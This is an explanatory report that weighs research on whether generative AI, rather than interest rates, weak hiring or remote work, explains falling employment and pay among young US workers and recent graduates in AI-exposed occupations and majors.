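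The natural check is the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young employment in the most exposed fifth lagged the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in the survey, which is too little to distinguish from zero. (The bureau's monthly survey is no help, since it finds between 23 and 48 young software developers in any month.)

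The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 at ADP's clients. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing 24.5 points faster than the least exposed, while ADP shows them lagging by 7.4. Some of this difference may come from the bureau's 2024 change to its population estimates, and a cruder count that ignores those estimates raises the overall gap in the survey from 2.2 points to 4.7. The ADP figures are probably a fair guide for a student heading for a bank, a consultancy or a software company. They overstate the problem for young people in general, and hospitals and schools may have hired many of the young office workers that other employers didn't.

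Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, used official records that match employers with their workers. These records don't give occupations, so Tucker measured the exposure of each industry in each state (banking in Ohio, say) and compared the most exposed fifth of these combinations with the rest. In that fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, through mid-2025, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. Reduced hiring was again the main reason, and the pattern appeared in most sectors.

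By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but mostly because the young workforce had shrunk. For example, an industry that has 100 young workers and hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40%. If its young workforce shrinks to 88 and it hires 35, the rate is back to about 40%, but it hires five fewer graduates each year.

Tucker also estimated how much interest rates contributed by tracing how unexpected rate changes up to 2023 would have affected each industry. Interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young employment, or about three points of the 12% fall. Tucker found no evidence that they explain the rapid drop in hiring. Some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, as in the ADP data.

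Europe appears at first to show a similar pattern. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) found that early-career employment fell in both the United States and the European Union after 2022, with larger relative declines in the more exposed groups.

Estimates differ on when the decline began. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' February note reports that in within-firm comparisons the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and it attributes the earlier losses at least partly to other causes. Other researchers date the start to before ChatGPT. A delay until 2024 is easier to reconcile with AI doing the work, since firms had time to adopt it by then. Few firms can have reorganised their work around ChatGPT immediately after its release, so an immediate drop would require employers to have cut hiring because of what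 they expected AI to do.

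## Is AI the cause of the decline?

American job adverts in the most exposed occupations began to fall in spring 2022, about seven months before ChatGPT came out, so something other than generative AI probably started the decline. AI could still have deepened it. The other main explanations are higher interest rates, weak hiring across the whole economy and the spread of remote work, and each fits part of the evidence. A more direct test compares employers that use AI with employers that don't, but large comparisons in the United States and Denmark gave conflicting results.

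### A slowdown that began before ChatGPT

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) analysed more than 238 million American job adverts from September 2019 to August 2025. Both work for Google, which has a commercial interest in the finding that AI is not to blame. Adverts for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began its steepest run of interest-rate rises in forty years.

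Almost half of the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Firms could hardly have replaced staff with generative AI by then. OpenAI had first let businesses build ChatGPT into their own software that March, and it did not launch a version with data protection for companies until August.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that adverts for junior and senior roles in occupations exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that junior adverts stabilised sooner. If AI mainly replaced beginners, junior adverts should have fallen further than senior ones.

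Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that, because workers age, an equal fall in adverts would reduce employment only among the young. If an occupation with 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody takes their place, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 drops from 400 to 300. The number aged 26 to 30 stays at 500 because the 25-year-olds have moved up. A hiring freeze for all ages therefore looks like a 25% loss of jobs among the young.

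Unemployment records also point to early 2022. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly benefit claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad group of occupations. Workers in highly exposed occupations normally have a risk 20% to 80% lower than workers in the least exposed. Their advantage grew during the pandemic, began to shrink in early 2022 and had vanished in some later quarters. Most of that change came before ChatGPT or soon after it, and the risk then levelled off instead of rising as AI spread. (A few states, including California and Washington, did see a later rise among computer workers.)

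Frank and colleagues then checked whether interest rates could explain the pattern. ChatGPT's release seemed to have a large effect on exposed occupations when the researchers ignored rates, but almost none once they allowed those occupations to respond differently to rates. This conflicts with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that exposed occupations are generally less sensitive to rates. The Federal Reserve cut rates to near zero when the pandemic began and raised them as it faded, so the pandemic may have caused some of the changes attributed to interest rates.

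Benefit claims miss graduates who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they compared its share of new starts in the most exposed tenth of jobs with its share of all new starts:

$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{exposed}} - s_{\text{all}}}{s_{\text{all}}}$$

If the class of 2022 took 10% of all jobs started in a given month but only 9% of those most exposed to AI, its gap would be −10. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths, with a larger share of exposed jobs in the first few months after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse, but their shortfall opened months before ChatGPT's release and hardly changed when it came out.

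The same graduating classes were also short of well-paid jobs, and this shortage was, if anything, clearer than the shortage of AI-exposed jobs. This suggests a generally weak job market for new graduates more than a problem specific to the work AI can do.

Frank and colleagues mention another change from 2022 that could have hurt programmers in particular. American firms had to start spreading the cost of domestic research, including software developers' salaries, over five years for tax purposes. If a firm earned $1 million, spent all of it on developers, and could deduct only a fifth of that cost in the first year, it would owe tax on $800,000 despite making no profit. Frank and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the tax change's effect on jobs. It also could not explain losses among receptionists.

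Firms' expectations of what AI would do might explain a drop in hiring in early 2023, but not one in spring 2022. Frank and colleagues also cite an experiment in which employers who were shown evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

AI could still have added to the decline later. The LinkedIn data track job starts only to December 2024, so they provide little evidence about the period when AI would have had the most time to take effect.

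### Did AI make exposed courses less valuable?

If AI had reduced the value of skills such as writing and coding, graduates who studied them should have done worse after ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues tested this with 3 million university syllabi. They scored each course by how closely its learning objectives matched the tasks that workers do, giving more weight to the tasks most exposed to AI. They then matched the scores to about 1.26 million graduates by university, subject and year.

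Before ChatGPT, taking more exposed courses made almost no difference to a graduate's first salary or the time it took to find a job. Afterwards, graduates who had taken more exposed courses found jobs sooner. Frank and colleagues also report that these graduates had higher starting pay in highly exposed occupations.

Both effects are small. Graduates whose courses were one standard deviation more exposed had job searches about 0.024 standard deviations shorter than the pre-ChatGPT pattern would predict. If search times had a standard deviation of six months, that would be about four days. The pay result is weaker than it sounds. Frank and colleagues' coefficients imply that, in jobs one standard deviation more exposed than average, graduates with more exposed courses earned 0.020 standard deviations less than their peers before ChatGPT and 0.005 less after it.

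Graduates also chose their own courses, so the most exposed programmes may have attracted stronger students. The syllabi end in 2017, and the salaries are estimates from a commercial model. Still, the findings do not suggest that exposed courses had become a disadvantage.

Before the release, a first job one standard deviation more exposed to AI than average paid 0.089 standard deviations more. Afterwards, that premium fell by about 70%, to 0.027 standard deviations. AI could have caused the drop by taking over some of the work, but so could anything else that hurt office employers after 2022.

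### Weak hiring across the economy

In a slow job market, people who already have jobs can stay where they are, but new graduates need someone to hire them. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, blames low hiring for much of graduates' difficulty finding work. Monthly hiring by American employers fell by a quarter, from 4.4% of their workforce in the year to May 2022 to 3.3% in the year to March 2026, about the same rate as in 2013 and 2014.

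The hiring slowdown extends far beyond jobs exposed to AI, as expected if a generally weak labor market is the cause. Hiring fell most in leisure and hospitality, and less in the industries where young graduates usually work. The information sector, which includes software publishers, has lost 8.5% of its jobs since 2023, but it employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

A companion analysis from EPI compares people aged 22 to 27 with and without degrees. Graduates score 1.00 on an index of AI exposure where the average occupation scores zero, while non-graduates score −0.61. Unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years. If AI were the main cause, unemployment should have risen faster among graduates.

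However, unemployment figures miss graduates who have settled for jobs below their qualifications. EPI also notes that 85% of young graduates work in broad occupational groups that have grown since 2023. But that growth includes workers of every age, and in the payroll records older workers account for most of it.

In a guest post for the research group Employ America, Raderman uses data to spring 2025 to argue that recent graduates' employment advantage was already shrinking before ChatGPT's release. In summer 2021 their employment rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than that of all workers. The gap narrowed by 0.6 points before the release and by another point in the following year. Raderman thinks AI was too rare to explain this, since only 3.7% of firms used it in September 2023. But the decline sped up from roughly half a point a year to a full point, so these figures do not rule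 out a change after the release.

The comparison between sectors better supports Raderman's case. In sectors where more than a tenth of firms used AI in 2025, employment of recent graduates fell behind that in other sectors during the four years before ChatGPT's release, but has kept pace since.

Raderman also points out that there are more graduates than before, especially in computer science. More applicants could raise unemployment, but they would make junior posts easier to fill, so they can't explain why fewer young people hold jobs in exposed occupations.

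Weak hiring alone can't explain the payroll results either, because employment of young workers rose by about 10% in less exposed occupations while falling in exposed ones. The recent losses also look unusually large. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses public employment records and finds a relative decline of about 16%, mostly among the youngest workers. This is outside the central range for earlier periods without a recession, although the result depends on how the researchers add up employment.

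### Remote work

Remote work could hurt beginners even without AI. New programmers learn partly by asking the people sitting near them, so a manager whose team works remotely may prefer to hire someone experienced. Like AI, remote work would affect office jobs more than manual ones, young people more than their seniors, and software development particularly badly.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) compares unemployment among American graduates before and after the pandemic. The rate for those under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while the rate for older graduates fell from 1.9% to 1.8%. The increase came from occupations that people can do from home, such as software engineering, where young graduates' unemployment rose by almost one percentage point. In jobs that must be done in person, such as mechanical engineering,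 young graduates' unemployment jumped relative to older graduates' in 2020 but soon returned to normal.

Emanuel and colleagues estimate from these differences that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment. The whole rise was about 0.6 percentage points, so remote work would account for roughly four more unemployed people per thousand young graduates in the workforce. The difference between younger and older workers remained when the researchers compared occupations with similar AI exposure.

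Records from one large company show how remote work could have this effect. Fortune (2026) reports that engineers received 18.3% more feedback on their code when they worked in the office, and that younger engineers benefited most. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. It went back to hiring them when the offices reopened, but still favoured experienced applicants for teams spread across several places. This comparison is better evidence than a national trend because interest rates and AI should have affected both kinds of team, though it covers only one firm.

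Harrington told Michigan Public that the picture could change over the next few years as generative AI develops (*Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds*, 2026).

Most occupations exposed to AI also allow remote work, so a study that measures only AI exposure may pick up the effect of remote work as well. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) estimated both effects together, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

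Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, as allowing for remote work hardly narrowed their gap. One study counts hires and the other counts people on the payroll. The precision of their measures also matters, because when two causes are this closely correlated, a statistical estimate tends to attribute more of the effect to the one measured more precisely. Adverts usually state whether a job is remote, but an AI exposure score is a rating of what software might do. Even if both had harmed juniors equally, Lambert and Schindler's method could therefore attribute most of the harm to remote work.

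Jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank teller, can help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. In the payroll data, employment of young workers fell in these jobs too. Remote work is an unlikely cause there, though online banking, rather than generative AI, may explain any decline among tellers.

### Employers that adopt AI and employers that do not

Exposure scores don't show which employers use AI. Researchers can get better evidence of whether AI is the cause by comparing employers that have adopted it with those that haven't, before and after adoption. A hiring slump that hit all firms equally would not create a difference between the two groups.

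Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) made this comparison in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, revised in May 2026, for about 281,000 American firms, using LinkedIn data on some 65 million workers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the sample but 16% of its employment.

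From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted generative AI and firms that did not. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment kept growing. Slower hiring caused most of the decline in junior employment, and fewer juniors left the adopting firms than before.

Hosseini and Lichtinger report that firms that adopted AI hired four fewer juniors each quarter, which they describe as a drop of about 80%. That percentage is based on the average for all firms, around five junior hires a quarter. The adopters are much larger and hired about 15 juniors a quarter, so their drop was closer to 25%.

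Two further results make AI a more plausible cause. Among juniors at adopting firms, employment fell about 7% in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Adopters' job adverts also became less likely to ask juniors to do the tasks most exposed to AI, though this result is only marginally significant. Adverts for senior roles showed no such change. The decline was largest among graduates of mid-ranking universities and smallest among those from the most and least prestigious ones.

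Firms do not adopt AI at random, however, and the adopters differed from other firms in many ways:

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
| Juniors as a share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Juniors in highly exposed occupations | 47% | 22% |
| In the information sector | 24% | 6% |
| In professional services | 28% | 15% |
| Headquarters in California | 20% | 14% |

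*Source: Hosseini and Lichtinger.*

If technology companies overhired during the pandemic and then cut back, firms that adopted AI would lose juniors even if AI had no effect. To account for this, Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors at the same firm and removed trends that affected juniors across a whole industry. The estimated decline was again about 9%. They also found that adopters had not cut junior employment more than other firms in response to earlier surprise changes in interest rates.

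These checks do not account for anything that hurt juniors more than seniors and also hurt AI adopters more than other firms in the same industry. Remote work could be such a factor if the firms that adopted AI fastest also had the most scattered teams.

The timing also complicates the case for AI as the cause. The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, when only about one in twenty of the eventual adopters had advertised for AI staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring juniors in anticipation, because leaving a post empty is cheaper than dismissing someone later. But as Frank and colleagues point out, junior employment across the whole sample had already begun to flatten relative to senior employment in mid-2022. The more convincing test counts time from each firm's first advert. It shows no difference in the two years before adoption, then a decline that starts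 about two quarters after adoption and reaches 8% after two years.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reach a different conclusion with better records. With help from Statistics Denmark, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and employment through December 2024, so they did not have to infer AI use from job adverts.

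Where an employer encouraged chatbot use and also provided tools and training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. But earnings and hours changed no differently for chatbot users than for nonusers, and Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects larger than 2%. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks.

The Danish data also show that a simple comparison can mislead. Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than similar workers who did not use them, but the entire difference predated ChatGPT.

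Young Danes did lose ground in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not reduced the share of early-career workers any more than other workplaces had. The largest reduction compatible with the data is a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so even in that case adoption would explain

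$$0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14$$

percentage points of a national fall of about 0.6, or less than a quarter of it.

The two studies conflict. Early-career workers made up about 8% of the Danish workforce in these occupations, so a cut of a third of a percentage point would mean about 4.5% fewer of them, half the American estimate. The American study classifies jobs by seniority while the Danish one counts young workers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

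The definition of adoption may explain more. Letting staff use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's operations around AI, and the firms that take the larger step may be the ones able to do without juniors. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided their own chatbots and training. Other evidence is also divided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors, while Frank and colleagues cite an American survey that found no fall in employment or job openings in occupations where people use AI more.

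Both methods miss effects that are the same across all firms, a problem economists call the "missing intercept". If every firm cut junior hiring by 5% because managers expected AI to do the work soon, a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such effects are small, partly because 99.5% of the workers who did not use chatbots said that AI had not affected their pay. But the survey leaves out people who were never hired, and Humlum and Vestergaard accept that hiring freezes in anticipation of AI may explain the decline among young Danes.

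### Which explanations fit a gap that is still growing?

A gap can keep widening for years after its cause stops getting worse. Suppose an occupation hires 25 graduates aged 22 every year and none of them leave, so it has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. In spring 2022 it cuts hiring to 20 a year and keeps it there. As each smaller class replaces a larger one, the number of young workers falls to 95 in 2023, 90 in 2024, 85 in 2025 and 80 in 2026. It then stops falling, and from 2027 the smaller classes start to reduce the number of workers aged 26 to 30.

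A single, lasting fall in hiring in 2022 could therefore produce a gap of about a fifth by mid-2026, limited to young workers and growing by about five points a year. The actual gap is 19% and has grown at a similar pace. If something has kept hiring low since 2022, the gap's continued growth in mid-2026 is weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it first appears.

| Explanation | Why it would affect mainly the young | Could it still be widening the gap in mid-2026? |
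|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Firms hire less, and the young depend on hiring | Only as an after-effect, since rates have begun to fall and hiring should recover |
| Weak hiring across the economy | The same | Yes, but it should also have hurt young people in less exposed jobs |
| A slump in technology firms | The same | Hardly, since most of the gap remains without those firms |
| More graduates | They compete for the same junior posts | No, because extra applicants do not reduce the number of posts |
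| Remote work | Novices need more supervision | Only if firms are still adjusting to a change that began in 2020 |
| Generative AI | It does tasks that firms used to give juniors | Yes, as models improve and more firms use them |

AI is the only cause in the table that has clearly been growing. It also fits the payroll finding that young people lost ground in jobs where users hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in jobs where they consult it. However, it fits the start of the decline badly, and it fits the Danish evidence only if employers cut hiring before they had the technology to replace anyone. Interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom and remote work probably explain most of the early losses. AI has probably added to the losses since about 2024, though nobody has a reliable estimate of its share.

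The evidence against AI also predates the gap it is meant to explain. The Danish records stop in December 2024 and Hosseini and Lichtinger's in March 2025, and METR's measurements show that AI models have become far more capable since then. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for detailed records of which workplaces use AI, to separate its effects from those of remote work.

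The payroll records will soon provide another test. If junior hiring fell once in 2022 and then held steady, the gap among 22- to 25-year-olds should stop widening by about 2027 and begin to appear among people in their late twenties. If it keeps widening among the younger group after that, employers must have cut junior hiring again, which interest rates would not explain well.

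## How recent graduates have fared, by field of study

Students choose a major before they choose an occupation, so data that track graduates by major are more relevant to them than payroll records, which show what jobs young people hold but not what they studied. Since ChatGPT's release, US graduates of the majors most exposed to AI have become less likely to have a job soon after college, and those who do have one earn less. Yet in summer 2026, unemployment among recent graduates as a whole was not noticeably worse than in earlier summers.

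### Scoring a major

The Census Bureau matches graduation records from participating colleges to official employment and earnings records. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) uses the matched records to compare successive graduating classes. Tucker also wrote the bureau's paper on hiring in exposed industries.

The records follow people into any industry, so a computer science graduate who works in a café is still counted under computer science. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, notes that too many studies of occupations miss such people. Comparing majors also avoids counting people twice when they change occupation, because a graduate's major stays the same.

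Raters can score an occupation because it comes with a list of tasks, but a major does not. Orr and colleagues therefore scored each major by the jobs its earlier graduates took, which they found in the American Community Survey. A major's exposure is the average of those occupations' scores, weighted by how many graduates went into each:

$$E_{\text{major}} = \sum_{\text{jobs}} (\text{share of graduates in the job}) \times (\text{exposure of the job})$$

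A major would score 0.65 if 60% of its graduates became programmers (exposure 0.8), 30% became office managers (0.5) and 10% became sports coaches (0.2).

The shares of a major's graduates in each occupation have to come from before AI could affect them. If researchers scored computer science by the jobs its graduates took in 2024, graduates whom AI had pushed into shop work would make the major look less exposed. EIG's *How students and recent grads are responding to the rise of AI* uses a similar method with graduates from 2009 to 2019, partly for this reason and partly to avoid the pandemic.

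Orr and colleagues sorted the majors into ten groups, from least to most exposed, and kept each major in the same group throughout. Hill reports that they list 142 majors with at least 1,000 graduates each between 2018 and 2022, and that the analysis also covers smaller fields and double majors. In *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, Palmer (2026) names computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education among the least.

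Those labels are broad. Education is near the bottom here, for example, but two kinds of teacher education were near the top of the Federal Reserve's ranking. Students who want to know about their own course need a score for that course, preferably from more than one measure.

*Graduation Disruption* (McClure, 2026), a blog post that reworks the paper's data, compares four measures of a major's exposure to AI. The first is the score from Eloundou and colleagues, the second counts only an occupation's core tasks, the third measures how much people use Claude for each task, and the fourth is the share of a major's graduates who work in the most exposed fifth of occupations. On all four, the more exposed majors generally had worse changes in employment and earnings between 2022 and 2024.

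### Fewer first jobs and lower pay

The U.S. Census Bureau published the main results in September 2026. In the most exposed tenth of majors, the chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by five percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13%, both relative to less exposed majors since 2022.

Hill explains that graduates count as employed if they worked for any length of time in the quarter immediately after graduation, so two weeks of bar work would be enough. The five points therefore represent people with no recorded job in that quarter, some of whom may have been travelling or studying for another degree.

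The earnings figure covers full quarters of work, so a graduate who starts in the last week of a quarter doesn't drag the average down. It also leaves out those with no job. If 80% of a class used to find work and 75% now do, and those who work earn 13% less, the class as a whole earns

$$1 - \frac{0.75 \times 0.87}{0.80} \approx 0.18$$

or 18% less than before. The 80% is only an illustration, but any realistic figure gives a total loss several points larger than 13%.

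Orr and colleagues compare the fall in earnings to the loss from graduating into a large recession. A recession normally hurts graduates of most subjects at once, but this loss was concentrated in a few subjects. Gioino (2026) points out in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* that the rest of the labour market meanwhile held up.

About half of the loss came from lower earnings within the industries that hire these graduates, and the rest came from a shift towards industries that pay less. Hill quotes the paper's account of graduates moving out of information and professional services, which include software publishers and consultancies, and into shops, hotels and restaurants.

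As a rough calculation, if graduates earn $60,000 in the usual industries and $30,000 in shops and restaurants, 13 of every 100 would have to move to shops and restaurants to lower the average by 6.5%, or $3,900. More would have to move if some went to industries that pay better than restaurants. Either way, most graduates of the exposed majors would still be working in the same industries as earlier classes, and Gioino's picture of a computer science graduate "ringing up groceries or bussing tables" would fit a minority.

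The share of graduates working at tills may be smaller than the retail figures imply, because the records show a graduate's industry but not their occupation. "Retail" may include people who analyse sales data for a supermarket chain. The fall in pay suggests that many of the new jobs are worse, but it can't show how many could be done without a degree.

Pay can be lower within industries even though the payroll evidence showed no clear relationship between young hires' starting pay and AI exposure, because the payroll researchers compared people in the same kinds of jobs. A computer science graduate who joins a software company's help desk instead of its programming team lowers the industry's average pay without lowering the salary for either job. The payroll data also omit bonuses and share awards, which official earnings records usually include.

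### Partial recovery

The losses shrink with time after graduation. People who entered the job market after ChatGPT's release have also changed jobs more often, which Orr and colleagues think is consistent with graduates accepting a weak first job and then moving to a better one. Employment and earnings in the most exposed group didn't fully recover during the study period, and the researchers don't yet have enough data to say how long the losses last.

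Gioino cites an analysis by the Strada Institute and the Burning Glass Institute in which 52% of graduates were in jobs that don't require a degree within a year of leaving college, and 45% were in them a decade later. Most of those graduates left college before generative AI existed, so the figures don't measure its effect. They do suggest that graduates who start in such jobs can find it hard to leave them, though some may have preferred the work.

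A major can remain among the better-paid ones even after a large fall in pay. McClure matched the exposure scores to Federal Reserve figures on early-career pay and found that computer-related majors still earned strong wages compared with most others in 2024. If pay in one major fell 13% from $80,000, it would still be $69,600, well above pay in a major that had held steady at $50,000. These comparisons include only people who found work, so they overstate how well graduates fare in majors where more of them have no job. They also can't show what the same students would have earned with a different degree.

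Pay later in a career matters too. An earlier Census working paper, *College Majors and Earnings Growth* (2026), found that the earnings of engineering and computer science graduates grew at least as fast as those of graduates in other subjects. Those graduates were from older cohorts, and Orr and colleagues can't yet tell whether the same will hold for people who start in worse jobs.

### What universities hear from their graduates

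The Economist's *Is AI putting graduates out of work already?* (2026) reached a similar result with separate data. It compared fields before and after the arrival of large language models, using ten years of annual surveys in which US universities ask new alumni whether they are working, unemployed or in further study. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) collects the answers.

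Between 2022 and 2024, the share of graduates in full-time work fell by 1.5 percentage points in the least exposed fifth of fields and by 6.6 points in the most exposed fifth. The 5.1-point difference is close to the five-point drop in the Census records, but the Census figure includes any job and covers only the most exposed tenth of majors.

The most exposed fifth included computer science, computer engineering and information science. The least exposed included education, philosophy and civil engineering. Engineering fields appear in both groups, so an engineering student can't learn much from a claim that engineering as a whole is exposed.

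The Economist updated the figures for the most exposed fields with data from 13 universities. Full-time employment among graduates in those fields was stable before ChatGPT's release, then fell from nearly 70% to 55% in the three years after it. The data usefully add the class of 2025, since McClure's version of the Census comparison ends in 2024, but 13 universities may not be typical of the country, and alumni choose whether to answer.

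The full-time employment figure also doesn't distinguish graduates who are unemployed from those who went to graduate school or found part-time work. And it includes full-time jobs in shops, so this survey, like the Census measure of employment, understates the number of graduates who didn't get the kind of job they wanted.

### How much of the decline is due to AI?

The Census results don't establish the cause. Orr and colleagues found that outcomes for the most exposed majors began to diverge immediately after ChatGPT's release, but Hill notes that the group's earnings had weakened before then. Some of the 13% may therefore be a continuation of that earlier decline.

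The choice of 2022 as the starting point also matters because it was an unusually good year for finding office work. According to The Economist, job postings on Handshake, a search platform for university students, are now 50% below their 2022 peak. If the most exposed majors gained the most from the boom, they also had the most to lose when it ended. Hill thinks it increasingly likely that AI is adding to the damage, but says that the technology industry's hiring correction must still be taken into account.

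The rise in the number of computer science graduates, which Raderman pointed out, is another possible explanation. It can explain why a smaller share of each class finds work, though not the payroll losses. If 1,250 graduates compete for 1,000 jobs and nobody can take any other job, 80% find work. With 1,333 graduates, 75% do. In this example, a 7% increase in class size lowers the share by five percentage points with no loss of jobs.

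Two analyses from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas suggest that employers want fewer people, which would count against this explanation. Smith (2026) concludes in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can complete more efficiently than people. Dodini and Smith examined millions of online job adverts in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* and found that generative AI was reshaping demand for labour in Texas.

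Two-thirds of the firms in a May 2026 survey of Texas businesses reported using AI, up from 40% two years earlier, so many of them began using it only after the class of 2023 had left college. AI is therefore a better explanation for the difficulties of the most recent classes than for the first losses in the Census records.

Smith's title attributes only "a role" to AI, and the Texas evidence covers just one state. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that, nationally, job adverts for occupations exposed to AI began falling before ChatGPT was released.

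In McClure's comparison by major, every field more than one standard deviation above average on the Eloundou score saw its employment outcomes worsen, which supports a link with exposure. But outcomes also worsened in some fields that AI seems unlikely to have hurt much, such as intercultural and international studies. Something other than AI must be affecting graduates in those fields, and it may be affecting computer science graduates too.

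### Unemployment among graduates as a whole

The best-known measure of how graduates are doing does not separate them by subject. The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* covers people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree or higher. Gioino reports that their unemployment rate was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) gives 5.7% as of June, compared with 4.1% for all workers. In a ZipRecruiter survey cited in the same article, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

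A degree used to protect people from unemployment, but recent graduates have generally had a higher unemployment rate than the rest of the labour force since late 2018, according to *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*, Raderman's guest post for Employ America. The gap was then about two percentage points, a little more than the June 2026 gap between 5.7% and 4.1%, although the definitions may differ slightly. Raderman also found that majors with higher exposure to AI had not necessarily had worse unemployment relative to before the pandemic. That 2025 finding does not cover pay.

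The New York Fed also tracks underemployment, the share of graduates in jobs that typically don't require a degree, such as café work. Gioino reports that it was 42% in the second quarter of 2026. EPI notes that the rate has risen only slightly in three years and is still lower than it was for people who graduated after the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. So the shift into restaurants and retail, however serious for some majors, hasn't transformed the job market for graduates in general.

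Fairlie and Wu made the most careful comparison for 2026. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had left education and whose highest degree was a bachelor's. They focused on June, July and August because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. Comparing summer 2026 with the preceding spring would have shown a rise that happens every year.

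The survey generally counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the previous four weeks. Fairlie and Wu use the term "sidelined unemployed" for graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader measure showed no significant increase in 2026.

Fairlie and Wu also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. A general slowdown would hurt all three groups to some extent, while AI should do most harm to beginners in office work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence across occupations that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do the work remotely, which is consistent with Emanuel and colleagues' findings. Fairlie and Wu describe their results as a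 picture of recent patterns and avoid strong claims about what AI caused.

### How both findings can be true

A graduate who settles for a worse job doesn't count as unemployed, so none of the earnings loss in the Census records would appear in Fairlie and Wu's results, even if it had continued at the same rate until 2026.

The five-point drop in employment should appear, but as a much smaller number. If the most exposed majors held a tenth of all graduates, a five-point fall there would change the average for all graduates by

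$$0.10 \times 5 = 0.5$$

percentage points. A tenth is a plausible size for the group most at risk, since EPI puts the share of young graduates who work in the technology industry at 10.3%. The next most exposed majors had smaller declines. If three further groups of the same size had each lost two points, the total would rise to 1.1.

Several features of the survey would shrink this number further. Fairlie and Wu's graduates are aged 22 to 25, so many of them left college a year or more before and have had time to recover. If a quarter of the sample had just graduated and the effect had halved for everyone else, the half-point would become about 0.3 points. Some graduates without jobs would also have gone on to a master's degree, which removes them from the sample. Another paper in the U.S. Census Bureau series found that some graduates responded to the Great Recession by going to graduate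 school.

A survey can't reliably detect a change that small. If 8% of 1,000 recent graduates surveyed one summer were unemployed, the margin of error would be about 1.7 points either way, and about 2.4 points for the difference between two such summers. Fairlie and Wu reduced the margin by combining several summers, but their finding of "no significant rise" doesn't rule out a rise of half a point.

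Fairlie and Wu's baseline could also lead them to understate the damage. They compared 2026 with the four previous years, and three of those summers came after ChatGPT's release. If the most exposed majors had already fallen behind by 2023, as the Census records suggest, the baseline includes part of their losses. The result is therefore good evidence that there was no sudden collapse in 2026, but weaker evidence that nothing had changed since 2022.

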